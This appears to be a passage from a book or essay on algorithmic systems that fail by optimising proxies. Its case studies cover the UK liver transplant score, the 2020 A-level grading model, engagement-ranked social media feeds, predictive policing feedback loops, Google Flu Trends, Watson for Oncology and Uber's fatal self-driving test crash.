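The scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the two sets of records described different kinds of people. NHS Blood and Transplant's reference patients for the two models fit this explanation. The one without cancer had a bilirubin level of 62, and the one with cancer had 22. Bilirubin is a waste product that builds up in the blood as the liver fails, so the cancer patient's liver was working better. Each model could look reasonable by itself, and the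 problem appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

Not everyone accepts that this was simply a mistake. According to a reader's comment beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and others pointed out in a published reply that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and that cancer can return after an early transplant. These points may justify a lower priority for some cancer patients, but it's hard to see how they justify predicting that cancer itself prolongs life. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes a benefit score that uses one model for both groups, which would remove the jump between models.

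The formula also gives no weight to quality of life. Two patients with identical predicted survival get the same score, even if one can work and the other has constant infections and itching so severe that she cannot sleep. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease often diagnosed in patients in their twenties or thirties, collected accounts from patients who had waited for years in a similar condition. In a joint statement, the charity asks for quality of life to count, but admits that it is difficult to measure across diseases. Narayanan and colleagues add that adjusting life-years for quality can give disabled people lower priority, so a badly designed weight could create a new unfairness.

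### The reply and the changes since

NHS Blood and Transplant replied to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives. It had some evidence before the launch that the system would save lives. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared models based on need, utility and benefit with the regional system. The benefit model reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most life-years. Narayanan and colleagues, despite their criticisms, accept that follow-up studies confirm an improvement.

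The official monitoring figures are less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, within a year of joining the list, 6% to 12% of patients had died or been removed because their condition worsened, depending on the year they joined. The range before 2018 was 10% to 11%. Only some years were clearly better than before, and the pandemic disrupted several. National sharing began at the same time as the score, so even a steady fall in deaths would not show which of the two had caused it.

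The formula has changed twice. In October 2022, after the problem with cancer patients, NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score. In May 2023 it set the weight for inpatient status to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though the factor was statistically significant. Both revisions kept the five-year cap. In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the first revision had worked for people with cancer.

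A larger change is now under way. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a draft of the official review in September 2025, endorses recommendations for a score that is based on need, including quality of life, and does not use age unadjusted. It also supports an appeals process and a calculator for working out priority scores. A score based openly on need would at least describe what the formula already mostly does. But if older patients do die sooner at the same level of disease, a model without age will underestimate their need. Narayanan and colleagues would rather collect better data, or constrain the formula so that recipients' ages match what the public considers fair.

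In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written one of the papers critical of the score, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023). The bulletin gave no date for a new formula.

### The 2020 A-level model

A constraint can cause as much trouble as a time limit. A levels are the exams that most English pupils take at 18 to get into university. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, wrote in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) that pupils would instead receive the grade they would most likely have achieved. Ofqual (2020) also told schools that adjusting teachers'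 grades would give results "the same currency" as those of other years. So the grading model had to give each pupil the right grade and hold the national distribution of grades steady.

Teachers sent in a proposed grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. For a large class, the calculation had three main steps:

1. Take the spread of grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject in recent years.
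2. Adjust it for prior attainment, by comparing this year's pupils with the earlier ones on their results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16.
3. Hand out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Let $c_k$ be the share of the school's past pupils who got grade $k$. Let $p_k$ be the share that national data predict for those past pupils from their GCSE results, $q_k$ the same prediction for this year's pupils, and $r$ the share of this year's pupils with usable GCSE records. The class's share of grade $k$ is then

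$$c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k).$$

The formula does not include the teachers' proposed grades. Small adjustments to the grade boundaries afterwards kept the national totals in line with earlier years. The table shows an invented class of 20 pupils, slightly stronger at GCSE than earlier classes.

| Grade | School's past results | After adjustment | Pupils given this grade | Teachers' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
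| A* | 5% | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| A | 15% | 20% | 4 | 5 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 6 | 7 |
| C | 30% | 30% | 6 | 5 |
| D | 15% | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| E | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0 |

Nine of the 20 pupils get a lower grade than their teachers proposed. The pupil ranked last gets an E, and would still get one if she had improved to the standard of a C but still ranked last. A brilliant pupil at a school with no recent A* has a similar problem, because only the GCSE results of the whole class can make an A* available.

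The constraint was much tighter than it needed to be to keep national results steady. If each pupil in a class of 20 independently has a 5% chance of an E, real exams would produce no E in $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of such classes. These fluctuations largely cancel out across the country, but the model removed them from every large class separately.

### Small classes and the results

Ofqual recognised that the results of a few past pupils are a poor predictor of the results of the next few. Pupils in classes of up to about five therefore received their teachers' grades, and in classes of up to about 15 the teachers' grades counted in part. This meant a pupil could keep a proposed grade in a class of five but lose it in a class of 25. Teachers' grades were generous on average, so the exemption helped pupils in small classes, which are more common in private schools. The precaution was statistically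 sensible and no rule mentioned the type of school, but the effect was to favour richer pupils. The share of entries graded A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2.0 at comprehensives.

In the results published on 13 August, the model had lowered about 39% of teachers' A-level grades. Many of those grades had to be lowered for results to match earlier years, so the 39% is not an error rate. Ofqual's test of the model on 2019, when pupils took exams, is a better guide to its errors. The model gave the exact grade in roughly 60% of cases, with large differences between subjects, and most of the wrong grades were one grade out. But teachers had not ranked pupils in 2019, so the test ranked them by their actual exam marks. The model probably did worse in 2020, when it relied on teachers' rankings.

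Holding the grade distribution steady does not prevent such errors. If two pupils deserve an A and a B and the model swaps their grades, the national totals stay the same. The model achieved the aim that Ofqual could check in the totals, but harmed many pupils in doing so.

Ofqual dropped the model's results on 17 August, after pupils protested. Its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports on the final grades, which were the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. This rule restored the teacher's grade for pupils whom the model had marked down, but the grade distribution was no longer steady, and differences in teachers' generosity remained.

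### The case for explicit formulas

Both formulas caused harm, but their critics could show exactly how. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient whose story the Financial Times told in 2023, found out almost by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue for a liver. Health service staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand it. She then found a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, which let her see how strongly the score depended on age. Nobody can test a surgeon's private judgement on invented patients this way. The regional system used before 2018 relied more on such judgements, so if some centres had favoured older patients, that would have been much harder to prove.

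The A-level model relied partly on teachers' judgement. Teachers' rankings determined which pupil got which of the available grades, and pupils could not appeal against their rank. Teachers may have ranked most pupils fairly, but outsiders could not check this by changing one fact and repeating the judgement, as they could with the formula.

However, an explicit formula can still escape scrutiny. In a joint statement, PSC Support complains that the weight of each variable in the liver score is unclear and asks for peer review of the calculation. Ofqual sent schools a film and a factsheet about its model in advance, but its *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) notes that the interim report came out on results day, too late for outsiders to test the details before pupils received their grades.

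Narayanan and colleagues also worry that committees can avoid moral arguments by using a formula that seems objective. No committee wants to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking alcohol, but it can treat a five-year window as a technical detail. They still think it can be good to write the criteria down, because people can then argue about a precise policy. That argument can only change anything if patients can calculate their own scores and someone has the authority to correct a result that nobody will defend. When Meredith looked into her score, doctors could not override it and she had no way to appeal.

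## Checking how people respond to the objective

A proxy can fit past data well and still fail after launch, because people adapt to whatever a system rewards. Goodhart's law describes this, and naviHealth's 1% target is one example. A reviewer can check for this before launch by asking who would gain from changing the proxy's value, and whether they could do so without serving the system's purpose. After launch, someone has to measure whether the system serves its purpose, using data that it does not optimise.

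The A-level model was easier to manipulate than the liver score. A patient can't easily fake a blood test to raise her liver score, but a teacher could freely raise a pupil's proposed grade, and in small classes that grade counted. Social media feeds are far more exposed to manipulation than either, because millions of people and companies publish posts to be seen and can tell within hours which kinds of post rank well.

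### How a feed ranks posts

The large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, which means clicks, likes, comments, viewing time and similar behaviour. When a user opens the app, the system works through four steps:

1. Predict, for each candidate post, how likely this user is to engage with it in each of several ways.
2. Multiply each prediction by a weight.
3. Add up the results to get the post's score.
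4. Sort the posts by score.

If $p_k(i)$ is the predicted probability that the user engages with post $i$ in way $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight for that kind of engagement, the score is

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(i).$$

In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets using ten kinds of engagement, including replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). A trained model predicted each kind of engagement, and people at the company chose how much weight to give each prediction. In the code that Twitter published that spring, a predicted like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a report to moderators −369.

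The weights matter a great deal. The table shows three posts with invented probabilities, scored in two ways.

| Post | Like | Comment | Reshare | Score if all weights are 1 | Score if a like is 1, a comment 30 and a reshare 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| A local newspaper article | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 1.45 |
| An insult aimed at a politician | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 2.65 |

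The new weights reverse the order, although the predictions, and therefore their accuracy, are the same.

The newspaper's editor can also respond. If a more provocative headline raises the chance of a comment from 0.04 to 0.09, the article's score under the second set of weights rises to 2.95, which moves it to the top of the feed even though it contains no more news than before.

### YouTube's watch time and Facebook's interactions

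Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on. Uploaders gained from misleading titles and thumbnails, and viewers who fell for them soon left. That year YouTube began to favour watch time instead, so a misleading thumbnail helped uploaders little if viewers quickly stopped watching. Watch time was a better proxy for viewer satisfaction, but it gave uploaders a reason to make longer videos, and people can regret the time they spent watching.

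Critics also suspected that YouTube's recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" to politically extreme videos. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. So at least some of this viewing reflected what people were already looking for.

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people, and said he expected users to spend less time on the site as a result. In principle, the new objective was closer to the purpose.

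The Wall Street Journal reported the details in September 2021, using internal documents from the former employee Frances Haugen. Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment. The last column of the table above uses these values. Facebook's researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on political content and news. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

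That figure is a party's own estimate, reported second-hand in an internal document, so it isn't strong evidence about politics in general. But you can easily predict the response by asking who gains from comments. A party wants to reach voters, and attacking an opponent is an easy way to start an argument under a post.

The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had lowered the weight of the "angry" reaction from five times that of a like to four times in 2018, and to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before. If they were right, the old weight was a mistake even for a company that cared only about activity.

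Other changes met more resistance. In 2020 Facebook stopped using predicted long chains of reshares as a reason to boost posts about politics and health. According to the Journal, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this to other posts if it would materially reduce interactions. In 2021 the company put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts, and in January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it would show more political content again.

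### Engagement and what users say they want

Finding out whether engagement serves users requires asking them. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

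Overall, they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so the feed that increased time spent also selected political tweets that people wanted less. Engagement had some value as a proxy for what people wanted, but it was a poor one for political tweets, and the average over all tweets hid this.

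The ranked tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards political opponents, by 0.24. Participants reported feeling worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets. The comparison with recent tweets from accounts the same user follows matters because a count of angry tweets alone could reflect whom people chose to follow.

The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person had said about them. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they dropped tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Stated preference is therefore also a proxy, at least for anyone who hopes a feed will improve political debate. A variant that broke ties between equally popular tweets by favoring the less hostile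 ones did better, reducing hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side.

Twenty tweets is a small pool, and Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected half of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differed, but weaker evidence about what a platform ranked by stated preference would look like.

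### Experiments on political attitudes

People can dislike a tweet without changing their attitudes. Researchers have mostly looked for lasting effects on affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on experiments with consenting users. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, as Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election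 Research Studies*. Their polarisation did not detectably change.

Other experiments in the project had similar results:

- Researchers removed reshared posts for three months from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), Princeton's school of public affairs.
- Another team cut users' exposure to like-minded sources on Facebook by about a third.
- For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements for six weeks before the election.

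None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. During the chronological-feed experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary ranking, so the comparison group may have had a tamer feed than usual, which would make an effect harder to detect.

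Newer experiments do not need a platform's cooperation, because a browser extension can reorder the feed before the user sees it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used this method with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved flagged posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another.

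People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly reach zero, but the results are more convincing together because the effects were in opposite directions, as the researchers expected. The changes had no significant effect on time spent on X or on rates of liking and resharing.

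*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger experiment, which tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025. One ranking moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and a second did the same but also moved down posts with insults and moral outrage. The other three added news from credible outlets, or replaced political posts with ones that would appeal to both parties or contradict stereotypes about them.

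Across all five rankings, the thermometer gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The broader polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which was significant at the 5% level. This index was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned in advance to test, so the result would be weak evidence by itself. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and the effect was close in size to what Piccardi and colleagues found. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

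Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise implies that X's own ranking had not maximised time spent. A less divisive feed therefore need not reduce the time people spend on a platform. Users may enjoy it less, since participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

### Switching a feed on and off

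*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) may explain part of the disagreement with the 2020 results. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of switching in either direction. The table shows how users who switched differed, in percentage points, from similar users who did not.

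| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column are. The researchers' explanation is that people who tried the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists it showed them, and kept following them after switching it off, so the chronological feed then contained those activists' posts too. Users had chosen their original setting themselves, so another possible explanation is that those who had opted out of the ranked feed were easier to influence than those who had stayed with it.

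Switching the feed on or off had no significant effect on affective polarisation, which agrees with the 2020 experiments. The study also found that a feed can shift people's opinions on particular issues without changing how they feel about the parties.

### Why the experiments can all be right

A chronological feed changes many things at once. It cut incivility on Facebook but increased exposure to untrustworthy sources, and the effects of those two changes could have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of hostile posts and little else, so their experiment was more likely to detect an effect of hostility.

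When people are asked also matters. Milli and colleagues asked people straight after each tweet how they felt, while the 2020 studies measured attitudes over weeks or months. A tweet can make someone angry without changing their views months later. Piccardi and colleagues found this pattern for anger and sadness, which changed in surveys placed inside the feed but not significantly in the survey afterwards.

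None of these experiments could detect the response that Facebook's internal documents described. Each one changed the feeds of a small share of users, so a politician had no reason to write different posts. If a ranking rewards attacks on opponents, much of the damage may come from parties publishing more of them, and those posts reach both the treatment and control groups. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have a larger effect if a platform adopted them for everyone. That is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without changing the ranking for a whole country or another large group that politicians and publishers care about.

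The evidence so far suggests that ranking greatly changes what people see but, over weeks or months, shifts their feelings about the other party by only a point or two on a 100-point scale, if at all. Its effect on what people choose to publish could be larger but is much less well measured.

### The platforms' reply

Platforms reply that they no longer rank by engagement alone. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that the company asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued watch time" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. Few viewers answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict the other viewers' ratings. YouTube also limits recommendations of videos that come close to breaking its rules. Facebook has asked users in surveys whether a post was worth their time.

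Lars Backstrom, Facebook's head of engineering for the feed, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company has a team to find and limit such abuse. He is right that no set of weights would be safe from exploitation. The important questions are how quickly a company notices it and whether the company accepts a fall in engagement to fix it.

Surveys bring the objective closer to the purpose. But Milli and colleagues point out that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, so engagement remains the main target. Predicted survey answers are also a proxy, and a company that ranks by them needs a separate survey to check the result. The same applies to chatbots that developers train on user approval. Outsiders can't judge how much surveys affect the ranking unless platforms publish the weights they give them.

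### Court and regulatory cases

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so recent lawsuits have focused on design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury in a civil case found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms, as Duffy (2026) reported in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, blamed them for anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and she said the harmful features included recommendation algorithms and auto-play, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026).

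The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. Both companies disputed the verdict, and Google argued that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

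Kaley's case was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to reach trial, and hundreds of school districts and state attorneys general have sued as well. The verdict does not decide those cases. The jury judged whole products, including their notifications and auto-play, and one person's injuries. It did not rule on engagement ranking separately, so the verdict doesn't show how much of the harm came from the feed's objective.

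Regulators can address the feed more directly. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their recommender systems, and to offer at least one option that does not use profiling. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke this law, citing infinite scroll, auto-play, notifications and the recommender system. TikTok had the right to respond before any final decision. In the United States, California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents.

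Letting people turn off the ranked feed may achieve less than legislators hope. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who turned it off held much the same opinions seven weeks later. Offering new users a chronological feed from the start might do more.

### Patrols that create their own records

A system can also distort its own data even when nobody is trying to game it. Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. The patrols record the crimes they find, and the police feed those records into the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to study the effects of this feedback.

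Imagine an urn with red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day:

1. Draw a ball at random, send the only patrol to that neighbourhood, and put the ball back.
2. If the patrol finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. The aim is for each neighbourhood to get patrols in proportion to its crime.

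If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The system could end up sending 90% of patrols to A indefinitely, and the records would seem to justify it.

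Now suppose the crime rates differ. Let $x$ be the share of red balls, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in each neighbourhood. The probability that the next new ball is red is

$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A + (1-x)\lambda_B}.$$

If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, A's true share of crime is 10/21, or 47.6%. When half of the balls are red, 47.6% of new balls are red, so the new records are accurate. But they lower the share of red balls, and when that share reaches 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are red. The share keeps falling past the correct value. Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually reaches zero, so a difference of one percentage point sends every patrol to B.

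The drift can be very slow. In this example, the ratio of black to red balls grows roughly with the eleventh root of the number of black balls, so a tenfold rise in the ratio takes a hundred-billion-fold rise in the number of black balls. The drift is much faster if the crime rates are further apart and the system discards old records, as real software does. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each round. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them.

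Police also learn about crimes from residents, whose reports do not depend on where patrols go. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the model's formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols, which is not far from the correct share. This generously assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. When the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial system then in use in Los Angeles and other cities, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports. The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, and its maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

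The proposed remedy is to discard some of the records. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, each record of a crime that a patrol finds in A has a 90% chance of being deleted, and each one from B has a 10% chance. The police keep residents' reports. In the simulations, the estimates then settled around the correct values. A police department can do this without access to the vendor's code, because it only has to filter the data it feeds in.

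The remedy corrects for how often patrols visit a neighbourhood, but not for what officers do there. If officers search more people per visit in neighbourhood A than in neighbourhood B, the filtered records will still be wrong, for the same reason that re-arrest data are. Detecting this requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police. For the Oakland data, the researchers Lum and Isaac used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived, which gave the simulations a correct answer to be compared with.

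## Examining how the system was built

Some faults are easier to find in a project's history than in its output. A patient group warned the developers of the liver score about its five-year cap three years before anyone used the score to rank patients. A reviewer who had read that exchange would have known to test the cap.

Engineering-driven development means building a system first and settling its purpose, theory and tests later, if at all. It has five common signs, and each suggests something a reviewer can ask to see.

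| Sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| No written purpose | A statement, older than the model, of the decision the system should improve |
| Data chosen because they were at hand | The other data the team considered, and why it rejected them |
| No domain expert with authority | An occasion when a doctor, driver or other specialist changed or blocked the design |
| A benchmark in place of a field test | Results from the places and users the system is meant for |
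| No condition for stopping | The result that would have made the team suspend or abandon the project |

A project can show some of these signs and still go well. Some of the data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed started from the data at hand but dropped a project when no target was good enough. The last sign is probably the most worrying, because a team that is willing to stop can recover from the other four.

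### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure, but usually about two weeks late. Google therefore had a clear purpose and an official number to compare its estimates with, but no theory of why people search for flu.

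The engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept 45 terms that fitted well. Suppose only one in a million unrelated terms follows the flu figures closely, by luck or because it also peaks in winter. Fifty million terms would include 50 of these, enough to fill the whole model. The engineers found searches about high-school basketball, a winter sport, among the good matches. They removed such terms by hand but could not catch the less obvious ones this way.

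Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which spread outside the usual flu season. Google updated the model that year, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In early 2013, its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

People with flu, people with a cold and people who have just watched an alarming news report may all type the same words. Google was also changing its search engine. In June 2011 it reported that it had started suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could have increased flu searches without an increase in flu. This explanation is likely but hard to confirm, because Google never published the 45 terms.

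A simple comparison with three-week-old CDC reports would have revealed the problem, because those reports estimated current flu better than Google's system did. Over the test period, the average error was 0.486 for Google Flu Trends, 0.311 for a model based on older CDC reports and the time of year, and 0.232 for a model that combined the two sources. The searches contained useful information, and Google's mistake was to use them alone. In *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) also stress that the problems of Google Flu Trends are not inherent to big data. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

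### Watson for Oncology

Google could check its estimates against official figures a few weeks later. Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for individual cancer patients, and IBM had no similar way to check them because nobody has a list of the right treatment for every patient. IBM trained the system with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. IBM told Fortune (2018) that the product covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used its "oncology and genomics offerings". Other news reports gave 230 as the figure for Watson for Oncology alone.

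STAT News' *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) drew on slides that the deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division had presented in 2017. It reported that IBM had trained the software on a small number of "synthetic" cases, meaning invented patients, and that the software's advice followed the views of a few specialists for each type of cancer. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) adds that one or two doctors did the training and that the team chose the number of cases without statistical advice. In one example from the slides, the software recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding, although the drug carried a warning against giving it to people who are bleeding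 seriously.

Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this kind of advice came up in system tests and never reached a patient. It also defended the invented cases, arguing that real records reflect older standards of treatment and the habits of a single hospital. The argument is reasonable, and a model trained on old records could well have recommended outdated treatments. But somebody has to decide the right answer to each invented case. If one or two doctors do that, a hospital on another continent that buys the software is getting their opinions. According to STAT, IBM continued to say that it had trained the software on data from real patients.

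The usual test of Watson's advice was whether other doctors agreed with it. The Daily Dot mentions a study from January 2018 in which Watson agreed with one hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists who decide on treatment together, in more than 90% of breast cancer decisions. That is some evidence that the advice was usually sensible, but not that the software helped, because a hospital gains little from advice it would have followed anyway. Suppose Watson and a board agree on 930 of 1,000 decisions. Watson could do a lot of good if it is right in 60 of the other 70, or harm if it is right in only five, but the agreement rate is 93% either way. Telling these cases apart requires examining the disagreements and finding out how the patients fared.

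According to the slides, IBM had also designed studies to produce favourable results. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM that the hospital had bought the product for marketing and could not use it for most cases. IBM said it had released 11 updates in the past year, some of which added national treatment guidelines. Raji and colleagues recount that the MD Anderson cancer centre, which had a separate Watson project, cancelled its contracts after spending $62 million. IBM sold much of the Watson Health business in 2022.

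### Uber's test car

Watson's developers relied on too few experts. Uber had the knowledge it needed, but its engineers had not built it into the software. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the company's self-driving test cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains in detail what the software did.

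The software first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from two things, the usual goal of objects of that class and the object's earlier positions. Three design choices turned out to matter:

- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal, so the software did not expect anyone to cross there. It could predict a crossing only by tracking someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian.
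- Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions.
- It treated "other" objects as stationary.

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
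| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it had only one position for her, which is not enough to calculate a speed. It therefore lost the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane.

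Uber's self-driving software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake hard for no reason, and it expected the human operator to step in. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the braking the software was permitted to use could no longer prevent a collision, so the car only began to slow gradually and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

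The delay probably mattered less than the failure to predict her path. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. Even if the car had started braking without the delay, it would have hit her only a few miles per hour more slowly.

The NTSB lists the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. People are bad at monitoring automation, and they get worse at it as failures become rarer. Uber had nevertheless removed the second operator from its cars a few months earlier, and it rarely checked videos of the remaining operators. It had also switched off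 the Volvo's automatic emergency braking because the Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other.

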